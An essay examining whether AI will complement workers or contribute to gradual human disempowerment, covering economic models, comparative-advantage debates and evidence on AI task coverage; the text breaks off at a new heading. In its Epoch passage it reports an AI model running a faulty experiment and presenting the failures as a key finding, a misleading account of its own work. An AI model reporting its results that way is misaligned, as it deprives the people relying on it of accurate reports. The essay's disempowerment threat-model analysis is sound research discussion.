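# Will AI strengthen workers instead of disempowering them? The complementarity objection to the Gradual Disempowerment argument

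## What the paper argues and what the objection must show

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step, without a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the idea. Most earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk dealt with people misusing a system or a system turning on its makers. Gradual disempowerment can happen without any person or AI planning it, because firms, governments and individuals hand work to AI for ordinary reasons of cost and quality, and together those decisions leave people with little say over the institutions they live under. The idea has since reached an audience beyond researchers. *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (CBS News, 2026) quotes a researcher who calls it "a civilization-scale problem."

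Some economists, and some people inside the AI companies, expect AI mostly to make workers more productive and harder to do without. If so, workers' bargaining power, meaning their ability to win better terms by threatening to leave or strike, should go up. This is the complementarity objection, also called the centaur objection after the human-computer teams that once played very strong chess. Its defenders are usually answering a different claim, that AI will cause mass unemployment. Kulveit and colleagues do expect people to lose work, but their argument is about influence, and work matters to it mainly as a source of that influence.

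### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues call an economy or a state "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies human preferences, borrowing a word that usually describes AI systems. They judge today's large institutions fairly well aligned and ask why, since they don't think this alignment is automatic.

Part of the explanation is explicit control. People vote, boycott companies, go on strike, and choose what to buy and whom to work for. The other part is implicit, and the authors think it matters more. Economies and states run on human labour and thought, so they cannot go on neglecting the people who supply both. The authors give the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, agronomists, shippers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, and the customer can pay because he too does work that somebody wants. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about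 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. People do most of the buying and much of the producing, so the economy responds to what they want. A government likewise depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a destructive ideology tends to die out with the communities it ruins. The authors suggest that people overlook this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

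"Gradual Disempowerment" next argues that if these systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken. A strike costs little to a firm that can run without the strikers, and a boycott by people with small incomes has little effect on sales.

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why reliance on people would fall. The first is competition, since a firm that keeps people in every decision will be slower than a rival that does not. AI is also easy to copy, while a specialist takes years to train, and employers must meet minimum wage, safety and social contribution requirements for people but almost nothing comparable for software. Another reason is what they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and students stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over. This leaves fewer skilled people and makes the handover more likely, so human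 work can decline before AI is good enough to do it.

Losses in one sphere then contribute to losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Even remedies can go wrong. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income from them. Households stay solvent, but the government no longer depends on their taxes, and they now depend on its payments. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that this moves the economic problem to the state, which was already under pressure.

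Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may grow richer, through shares or state payments, while the part of the economy they direct shrinks towards nothing. Measured economic growth would be strong. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain necessities, either because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because the supply chains for human goods decay for lack of paying customers. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction. Rising wages are good evidence against absolute disempowerment but weak evidence against relative disempowerment, which can proceed while everyone's pay goes up.

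### A bookkeeper and her software

Most of the dispute depends on a few economic terms, which a bookkeeper's job can illustrate. She works in a small office and keeps the accounts of local shops. Her job consists of tasks, which are units of work that often have several steps. She types in receipts, matches them against bank statements, chases missing invoices, and tells a shop owner whether he can afford a second van.

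Suppose a bookkeeper gets software that reads receipts. It takes over that task completely, but she can now serve thirty shops instead of fifteen, and if enough shops want the service, an hour of her time is worth more than before. AI *complements* a worker when more AI raises the value of that worker's labour, and *substitutes* for the worker when it lowers that value. So AI can replace a person in a task while complementing the same person in the job. The software will substitute for the bookkeeper if it learns to do the rest of her work (matching, chasing and advising) and shop owners buy it directly. If bookkeeper and software together do better than either alone, the pair is a *centaur*. This lasts until *full coverage*, when AI can do every step of a task, or every task of a job, well and cheaply enough that adding a person is no longer worth the cost.

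The *labour share* is the part of national income that people receive for their work. The same calculation works for a single office. Suppose an office earns €200,000 a year after rent and other bills and pays €120,000 of that in wages, so its labour share is 60%. With AI software it earns €400,000, wages rise to €160,000, and the owner and the software company divide the rest. The staff now earn a third more, but their share has fallen to 40%. An optimist who cites the higher wages and a pessimist who cites the lower share can therefore both be right.

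### Four premises

To defeat the paper, the complementarity objection has to establish all of the following.

1. AI raises the value of human work.
2. The rise lasts.
3. Workers can turn their higher value into bargaining power.
4. Bargaining power at work preserves people's influence over the economy and the state.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) models a case in which only the duration fails. A firm asks a worker to train the AI that will take over the worker's job. Because successful training ends the job anyway, the threat of dismissal is much weaker, and the firm has to pay more to keep the worker from shirking. The higher pay leaves the worker better off, but it ends when the job does.

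If an AI assistant lets nursing aides do part of a nurse's work, an hour of an aide's work becomes worth more to the hospital. But each aide still has little bargaining power if the hospital can hire any of a thousand others who use the same assistant. And a few thousand engineers might have enormous leverage over their employers without improving everybody else's political standing.

The objection and the paper are closer on the last premise than they look. Kulveit and colleagues hold that a society's dependence on human work gives people influence over it, so they cannot easily deny this when an objector says that the dependence will continue. But they can ask how many people the society will depend on, because the objection is about the value of a worker and the paper is about whole systems that rely on people in general.

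People might also keep their influence through votes or share ownership after their labour has lost its value. This would be a serious but separate objection to the paper, and complementarity does not support it.

### Who makes the case, and for how long

MIT labour economist David Autor and Google executive James Manyika make the best case for the first premise in *A Better Way to Think About AI* (The Atlantic, 2025). They sort tools into two groups. Dishwashers and automatic transmissions work without oversight and make the user's skill unnecessary, while chain saws and stethoscopes are of little use, or even harmful, without a skilled user. AI can be either kind of tool, depending on how people design and use it, but not both at once in the same task. They think collaboration is easier to achieve than automation because it tolerates error. A transmission that sometimes fails to shift is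 unacceptable, but a doctor still learns more with an imperfect stethoscope than with none.

To their credit, they present mixed evidence. In a study of 2,133 diagnostic cases, centaurs (doctors who reviewed AI suggestions before answering) were right on roughly 85% more cases than doctors alone, and on 15 to 20% more than AI alone. But they also describe an experiment in which radiologists were given the predictions of a tool that outperformed two-thirds of them, and did not improve on average. The radiologists often overruled its confident predictions and deferred to its unsure ones. So AI raises the value of expert work *if* someone builds it for that purpose, as much of the essay advises, but firms may not take this advice. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) describes a proposal whose proponents share the essay's hope but worry that economic incentives and business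 habits favour tools that substitute for workers. They want the public sector to nudge those incentives.

Autor and Manyika make only a modest claim about how long AI will complement workers. They wrote in The Atlantic in August 2025 that AI was not ready for full automation and probably would not be "for most of the next decade." They expect it to take over some diagnostic tasks and perhaps, one day, driving. Manyika still thinks jobs are harder to automate than Silicon Valley believes, as he told Platformer in *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) considers a wider range of scenarios, including the complete obsolescence of human labour. The Atlantic essay is about how to design tools and preserve expertise, and it never mentions gradual disempowerment.

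Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, comes closer to a timetable. His essay "The Cyborg Era" is named after the present period, in which humans and AI both contribute to a wide variety of work, and it gives reasons to expect this period to be long. AI acquires abilities at uneven speeds, physical work needs robots as well as models, and products have to fit local laws and customs. Krier also compares AI's arrival to immigration and globalisation, which brought new pools of intelligence into economies slowly and unevenly. He expects the era to last at least until a human "adds negative value/gets in the way", computing power is highly abundant, bottlenecks have disappeared and there is no demand for anything human.

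Those conditions are demanding, but Krier's claim is still about a transitional period. In *And once they take our jobs*, an essay that quotes Krier at length, Zvi Mowshowitz asked what "a long time" meant, and the answer was on the order of 10 to 20 years. Mowshowitz accepts much of the claim but still expects unemployment to rise steadily and labour power to fall in the second half of such a period. He also points out that Krier assumes humans will remain the beneficiaries of the economy AI runs when it no longer needs their help. That assumption matters more for the paper than any date, because Kulveit and colleagues wrote it to dispute that assumption, and the passages Mowshowitz quotes, which are about jobs, contain no argument for it.

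David Oks's *Why I'm not worried about AI job loss* states the mechanism most plainly, in a passage that *Don’t trust the robots, even if they won’t steal your job* quotes. Oks writes that what matters is whether adding a human can increase or improve the output of a production process. Even if AI is better at every task, there can still be work for people, as long as humans and AI together do better than AI alone. In software, for example, someone still has to tell the coding agent what the company or its customer wants. Oks notes that job postings for software engineers rose in the year after the release of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He adds that slow organisations delay replacement, that people buy far more of many things when prices fall, and that societies have always used their surplus to create new jobs.

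Oks concludes that ordinary people need not worry. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a reply by a researcher on gradual disempowerment, accepts much of what Oks says about production but rejects his conclusion, because people can stay employed while their wages come under pressure, firms stop hiring juniors, and the owners of AI collect the gains. The reply also points out that Oks admits bottlenecks erode but doesn't discuss how fast. Oks doesn't say when his optimism would stop being justified, or argue that it will always be justified.

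The economist Noah Smith offers a permanent version of the objection. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs however good AI becomes. He relies on comparative advantage in the textbook sense, which depends on how much each party gives up by doing a job. An AI that does the job better may still have more valuable things to do. Oks uses the same term to mean that a human still adds something to the AI's output. That stops being true once AI covers every task, as happened with chess centaurs (teams of a human and an AI). Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* estimates that the human in those teams added something for about ten years. Smith's version still applies after that point, though it supports the claim that people will have work better than the claim that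 the work will pay well.

### What the paper already concedes

Kulveit and colleagues accept that wages could rise for a while. They print a graph of a simplified economy in which the fraction of tasks that AI cannot do falls to zero within a fixed time. Wages grow at first, then collapse before AI has taken over the last task. The graph draws on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and the paper presents it as one potential trajectory. The curve's shape depends heavily on the assumption that AI will be able to do every task by a fixed date, and anyone who rejects that assumption can reject the collapse.

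The objectors predict higher pay for workers who use AI, but the first part of the paper's curve also shows higher pay, so we can't use a good wage report in 2026 to decide between them. Krier and the paper could even both be right, if workers do well for ten or twenty years before their pay falls.

The paper's other concession weakens its case more. *Gradual Disempowerment* lists as an open research question how to distinguish beneficial augmentation of human abilities from harmful displacement of human influence. It offers no test for this, and one would be hard to devise because the same help can do both. The paper's discussion of culture notes that AI which helps a person write also steers what the person writes, by suggesting phrasings and shaping choices. The bookkeeper is in the same position if she passes on the software's advice about the van, since she serves more shops and earns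 more but decides less herself.

Two disagreements remain. The first is whether the period in which AI makes workers more valuable will end, and how soon. The second is whether workers would gain influence that lasts after employers stop needing them, which is uncertain even if that period is long. A temporary rise in bargaining power could still do lasting good if people used it to secure ownership or legal rights while employers and governments depended on them. Neither Krier's figure of 10 to 20 years nor the paper's curve shows whether they would.

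## When AI raises a worker's value and when it stops

The tasks in a job usually depend on one another. If a bookkeeper matches every receipt correctly but misses the tax deadline, her client still pays the fine. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modeled this dependence and named the model after the O-ring, the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Kremer multiplied the qualities of the steps instead of adding them, so one bad step spoils the product and a better step raises the value of all the others. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, use the same multiplication to work out what happens to a worker when machines take over some of her tasks. Their answer provides the clearest mechanism so far for the first premise, that AI raises the value of human work.

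### One worker, four tasks

The worker in this model has a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one of her tasks, she spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

In a made-up example, a job has four tasks, the worker has one unit of time, and the quality of each task equals the time she spends on it. Output is the product of the four qualities, so she does best by giving each task a quarter of her time, which produces 0.25⁴, or 1/256. That amount is one unit of output. Her employer then gets machines that do any of the tasks at quality 0.25, as well as she did.

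| Tasks done by machine | Quality of each task she still does | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | none left | 1 |

The machines are no better than she was, so the whole gain comes from her extra time. Automating the first task would raise output even with a much worse machine, as long as its quality was above about 0.11.

In the last row, she does only one task, but without her output would fall from 4 back to 1, so she accounts for three quarters of output. More generally, if she does the last task at quality 1 and a machine could do it at quality *m*, she accounts for a fraction 1 − *m* of output. That is 75% when *m* is 0.25, 10% when *m* is 0.9, and nothing when *m* is 1.

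Leaving aside what the machines cost, this fraction also limits her pay. At the start, the employer could pay her at most 1, since she made everything. The limit rises to 3 when three tasks are automated and the machine for the fourth is poor. It falls back to 1 when that machine reaches 0.75, and to 0.4 when it reaches 0.9. Her maximum pay therefore triples and then drops below where it began, even though she is still better at the fourth task than the machine.

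Gans and Goldfarb claim only that labour income can rise under partial automation. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a blog post about their paper, draws an optimistic conclusion about labour's share of income, which can fall even when labour income rises. In the example, the worker's pay can triple while her share of the output falls from all of it to three quarters. Gans writes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages is harder to predict in the final stage, once full automation becomes credible, because the worker may contribute more while the firm's alternative to employing her also improves.

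Even before that stage, a more valuable worker can lose her job. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* describes a hypothetical firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each worker learns to make ten a day and customers still want only about ten a day in total, the firm needs one worker. If the price falls and customers buy far more calculators as a result, the firm hires more workers.

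The effect on pay also depends on which task is automated, according to work by Autor and Thompson that Gans summarises. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the unusual cases and conversations with clients remain, so fewer people qualify for the job and those who do can earn more. If software takes over the hardest part instead, more people can do what remains, and pay may fall even as employment grows. The focus mechanism leaves this out because it covers only one worker, not how many others could do her remaining task.

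Employers also gain more from automating a job's last task than its earlier ones. If automating a task costs $10 million, an employer who spends it on a job with twenty tasks left still needs the worker for the other nineteen, but one who spends it on a job with one task left saves the whole salary. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* concludes that long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, have more to fear than management consultants, although consultants' work is more exposed to AI. A reader's comment under the essay adds that if firms wait until one task is left and then invest heavily in automating it, a worker with a complicated job will become "more and more valuable" and then suddenly lose that value.

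### A step, a task, a job, an economy

AI that "can do" a kind of work may do only part of it, and the consequences depend on how much. If AI can read the total off a receipt but can't tell a business lunch from a private one, a bookkeeper still has to look at every receipt, and the software may save her little time. Once AI can do the whole task, she no longer has to look at the receipts.

Something similar happens between tasks. *Workflows and Automation* models workers who get better at one task by doing related ones. They keep doing some tasks that a machine could do because the practice helps them with the rest. Automating the first few related tasks therefore hardly changes output, but automating the remaining ones changes it much more. So even if AI seems to make little difference to a job for a long time, a large change could still follow.

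When AI does every task in a job, the worker has to find another job, and her pay depends on what other jobs offer. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models how total income from work can then collapse while average pay in the remaining human jobs does not, because the loss comes from a fall in the number of jobs. A pay survey of people who still have work would therefore miss most of the loss.

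Across the whole economy, workers have no other job to move to unless new kinds of work appear. Noah Smith, whose optimistic case rests on comparative advantage, points out in Noahpinion that they always have. Nobody in 1950 worked in digital media marketing, and the number of occupations has grown through centuries of automation. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives a good answer to this. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task a human can.) It breaks work down into small mental operations and argues that new jobs only recombine old ones. A "prompt engineer" decides what output is wanted, writes a request, reads the result and judges whether to try again, all of which people did before chatbots. If AI can perform these operations, it can also do the new jobs as soon as they appear.

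### Wages can fall before the last task goes

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) distinguishes three stages. In the first, AI is a tool that needs a human user. In the second, AI does some essential tasks alone while others still require people, and in the third it does all of them. If the first stage lasted forever, AI would become so plentiful relative to human thought that its share of income would shrink towards zero, and workers would receive whatever did not go to the owners of physical capital. In the third stage, AI can replace human thought, and the share of income going to physical capital (mainly computers and robots) rises towards 100%.

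The dispute over complementarity is largely about the second stage, when optimists expect wages to be protected by bottleneck tasks, those that production needs and AI cannot yet do. Korinek and Suh's model shows that this protection may not last through the whole stage. In the model, production needs every kind of task, and machines can do all tasks below a complexity limit that rises over time. Automation raises wages at first, because machines do more and the tasks left to people become the scarce part of production. But displaced workers all have to move into those remaining tasks, which can lower wages. Gans and Goldfarb's worker uses her freed time to do her own job better, but across an economy, millions of people with freed time compete for the same work.

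In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour. Total wages rise until machines do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. The fall is complete once machines do ten elevenths of tasks (about 91%), when one task in eleven still requires a human. With equal amounts of capital and labour, labour stops being scarce when machines do only half the tasks.

These examples hold the amount of capital fixed. If people save and invest, more machines make labour scarce again, and wages depend on a race between automation and investment. In the simulations behind the wage graph in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Korinek and Suh consider four futures:

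- Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end. Wages and output grow together at about 2% a year.
- Machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up.
- Machines can do everything after five years. Wages collapse after about three.
- Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

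The main difference between the first future and the next two is whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. If it does, growing computing power reaches that limit and wages collapse, however much people save. If it doesn't, some work always remains for people, and wages can rise forever as long as automation is slow enough. With the values Korinek and Suh use, that means machines take over less than about 18% of the remaining human tasks each year.

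An upper limit on task complexity seems more likely than not, at least if we consider only what machines are able to do. Korinek and Suh note that the human brain has finite computing capacity, so it is hard to see how the tasks it performs could be endlessly complex. The better reason they give for expecting a long tail is that society may *choose* not to automate some work. Even an endless tail may not keep wages rising. When they add to their model a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages in the otherwise favourable first future peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after about 25.

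### What a worker earns after full coverage

When wages "collapse" in Korinek and Suh's model, they fall to the level they would have had with no automation, not to zero. The simulations start from an economy where machines already do 61% of tasks and wages are well above the no-automation level, so wages fall by nearly two thirds. They may later rise again if AI also speeds up research and technology improves quickly.

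Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what determines pay in the long run. He assumes that AI can do all work given enough compute (computing power), and that compute keeps growing. An hour of human work is then worth the price of the compute it saves. If a model would need €20 of computing time to do an accountant's hour of work, the accountant can earn €20 for that hour.

The labour share still goes to zero. Suppose a hundred workers earn €5 million between them and the owners of compute also receive €5 million. If compute grows until its owners receive €495 million, and nobody's wage changes, the labour share falls from 50% to 1%.

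Restrepo puts a human brain at 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, all the world's computers at about 10<sup>21</sup>, and the long-run potential at up to 10<sup>54</sup>. On these numbers, the world's eight billion brains still have at least tens of thousands of times the capacity of its computers. The share could therefore take a while to collapse, unless AI learns to do human work with much less computation than a brain uses.

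He also argues that total wages end up no lower than they were before AI. Workers could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so an efficient market must pay them at least that much. The argument depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that a zone without AI would have to bid against the AI economy for farmland and energy, though he expects AI to expand the supply of such resources. He also takes "before AI" to mean an economy with no compute, so the argument doesn't rule out a large fall from today's wages.

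How the decline happens depends on what limits automation. If compute is the constraint, firms automate gradually, workers move between tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If the constraint is that nobody yet knows how to automate a task, a discovery can remove it suddenly. When AI takes over the last task a skill is useful for, pay for that skill drops at once to the cost of the compute. The limit on the O-ring worker's pay also drops at once if the last machine improves in one jump.

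### Comparative advantage and the price of another copy

Smith's permanent version of the objection has to hold even when AI is better at everything. In his example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long appointment and a human doctor produces $200, but the same compute would produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer. Using it as a doctor gives up $1,000, so the human sees the patient. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* makes a similar case for radiologists, arguing that compute that could read thousands of scans is too valuable to use for talking to one patient.

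Kulveit replied to this argument in February 2026. A human engineer who sees patients has to stop engineering, but an AI can do both if someone starts a second copy. Having an AI see patients therefore costs only as much as running another copy. He pointed out that comparative advantage would still be literally true if the price of human labour fell to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* similarly concluded that where AI is better at every task, the cost of one more copy, plus any robot it needs, determines the human wage.

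If compute can do an hour of a translator's work for $0.10, the wage for that work cannot stay above $0.10 an hour. The translator need not be dismissed, and she can have all the work she wants at that price. More generally, *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them, or pay above any particular level. For example, we still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

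Smith anticipates a version of this reply. He argues that however cheap AI becomes, a richer society will find more valuable uses for it, and demand will push its price back up. This holds only if supply cannot grow to meet demand. If producers can supply another hour of AI work for $0.10, they will keep adding hours until the least valuable use is worth $0.10. An hour of the AI doctor's work will then be cheap, however valuable the AI engineer's work is. Restrepo reaches the same result from trade theory, treating AI as a large country that trades with a small one. The small country can specialise, but the large country keeps making both goods and sets their relative price.

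Smith accepts the condition in the 2026 repost of his essay. He writes that he never claimed people would certainly keep good jobs, only that they might if something limits AI but not humans. On that reading, he and Kulveit agree about the theory but disagree about whether such a limit will exist.

A wage of ten cents an hour would not have to mean poverty. If Restrepo's guarantee held, ten cents would buy at least what an hour of unaided human work produces, because AI would have made nearly everything else cheap. The danger is in the things AI cannot make cheap, such as energy, which people and data centres both need. Smith says that AI's owners might bid the price of energy beyond what ordinary people can afford. Kulveit and colleagues' paper also includes this as a route to absolute disempowerment.

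### Scarce compute and human company

Kulveit's reply is weaker if another copy of the AI is expensive, as it may be for some time. Korinek and Suh consider what happens when AI suddenly becomes able to do many new tasks but the chips for them do not exist yet. People go on doing most of the work, and the owners of the few available chips earn very high returns. Wages fall as chips accumulate, but once machines have taken over all of those tasks, further chips make the remaining human work more valuable and wages rise again. Korinek and Suh write that this adjustment "may last long". The shortage should still end, because people can make more chips. Smith is more hopeful that it will last, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years.

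A government could make the shortage permanent. Smith's repost recommends laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. Korinek and Suh calculate that, in their 20-year scenario, wages would grow exponentially instead of collapsing if a government let automation run freely for 14 years and then held it to the pace that is best for wages. But the economy would give up more output every year, until it was giving up almost all of what it could have produced. A government would have to keep refusing that wealth on workers' behalf, and *Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether governments will keep serving people who have become unnecessary.

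The other exception is work that customers value because a person does it. Restrepo doubts there is much of it. He asks whether a parent would refuse a sick child far better AI treatment because it lacked "the human touch", and he assumes that enough compute can make up for that lack. This is persuasive for medicine, but less so for a football match or a friendship, where people aren't looking for a better-performing machine. If no amount of compute is an acceptable replacement, the cost of another copy doesn't limit the wage, and Smith may be right that a very rich society would happily pay $300 for a haircut.

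Whether such work could support most people depends on how much of their income customers would spend on it. If they always spent a tenth, the labour share could not fall below a tenth of their spending, which is well above zero but far below today's level. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers, though they doubt that all of these will stay human. Robot priests might become hard to tell from human ones, and people might stop tolerating human judges if AI judges proved much fairer.

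## How much of the work AI covers now

Chess has the longest public record of people and computers working as a team. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had won 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov wrote in the New York Review of Books in 2010 that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The computer made both players stronger, but it also made Kasparov's best skill less scarce.

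In 2005 the website Playchess ran a "freestyle" chess tournament open to any mix of humans and computers. According to Kasparov, the mixed teams beat even the strongest machines playing alone. The winners were two American amateurs using three computers, who defeated grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the way they worked with the machines. Computers could already beat almost any unaided human by then, so people could still be useful after machines had surpassed them.

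Nobody knows exactly when humans stopped improving on the play of chess engines. Kevin Kelly's book *The Inevitable* (2016) reports that centaurs, or teams of humans and engines, won 53 games at a freestyle tournament in 2014, while engines alone won 42. That suggests people still added something, although the win counts mean little without the number of entries of each kind. Engines have since become much stronger. Correspondence chess, where players may use engines, doesn't settle the question, because the leading players now draw almost every game and a small human contribution would hardly show in the results. Astral Codex Ten's estimate that humans added something for about ten years is consistent with this record, but so is an estimate several years longer or shorter.

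Chess may also be a poor guide to jobs. Its rules never change, every game has a clear result, and an engine can practise against itself millions of times. A bookkeeper's client may not know what he wants until she asks him, and nobody may ever find out whether her advice was right. This could make her harder to replace than a chess player, but without clear results, a firm could also fail to notice when she stops adding anything to the AI's work.

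### Teams in experiments

An employer who already has the AI will ask whether a worker using it does better than the AI alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that allowed this comparison. On average, the teams did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%.

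Those two cases follow the general pattern. Teams tended to gain when the human was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better, probably because people who know a subject well can tell when to overrule the AI. Teams also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

If that pattern holds, each improvement in AI moves more tasks into the group where adding a person makes the result worse. But the experiments used older AI, and many just showed a person the AI's answer and asked for a decision. A workplace can instead divide the job so that the person and the AI each do what they are better at. The doctors in the diagnostic study that Autor and Manyika cite did beat the AI alone, so the 2024 average does not apply to every team of people and AI.

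Newer evidence comes mostly from people using AI at work, under less controlled conditions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) describes a survey at OpenAI in which the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount to keep the best coding agents. This is only an opinion about a hypothetical trade. It fits the first premise well for the researchers who would stay, but less well for the 40% who would be cut.

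### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It was about an hour in March 2025. The paper estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year.

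The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more solid than the horizons' length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for them than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

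A time horizon is also far from full coverage, because an employer can rarely dismiss the person who does a task if the AI fails at it half the time. The tasks used to measure time horizons are also tidier than most work. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's estimates that, in its own research, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour assignments without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour assignments, up from 13%. If the two sets of tasks were alike, a model with a 27-hour horizon should do far better than that. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the rise is not a clean measure of ability.

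Ramez Naam, an author and investor, puts more weight on this gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart, using the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. That length is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, according to Naam's figures as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The extrapolations are 33 and 41 times longer. Some of the difference may come from the choice of tasks, since a researcher can give an agent a problem nobody could solve, while METR picks tasks it knows how to score. Even so, when a firm decides whether it still needs an employee, the work in question is more like OpenAI's than METR's.

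Success rates also vary widely within one job. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve models. A researcher who does both still has plenty to do.

Price matters as well. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. OpenAI presumably pays less than that for its own models, and its researchers use agents far more heavily than most workers would. But few firms would spend that much to replace a bookkeeper.

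### Work that is hard to check

Bottleneck tasks are most likely to remain where answers can't be scored automatically. METR has started to test such work. It asked models to design evaluations for its staff to use, and the staff judged none of the evaluations good enough. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. METR has only a few of these test tasks, so the results give little idea of how fast AI is improving at this kind of work. However, Faisal notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

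The research group Epoch AI went further by giving models its own staff's work and grading the results by the standard it applies to employees. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to answer in, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but again no model met the employee standard on any task.

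This is good evidence that people still add something at Epoch, since someone has to find and fix the mistakes. It is weaker evidence about how long they will. A model that improves from 65% to 82% may save its user time, but the employee stays until the model passes, so most of the progress towards replacement happens before anyone's job changes. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test's designers drop each task that AI masters, the results will keep showing that AI has mastered none of the tasks.

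Anthropic's figures are quite different. In September 2026, the company published an estimate that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people supervised the work. The figure therefore shows how fast people are handing over the lead, but not how much of the work would still be acceptable without them.

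If human tasks were holding Anthropic's research back, this shift would have sped it up only a little. METR had access to internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The speed-up was probably mostly because of AI, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how firmly it supports these findings. The findings are also consistent with there being essential human tasks that people have so far managed to do fast enough. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes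 such tasks at OpenAI, where people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### Who gets hired

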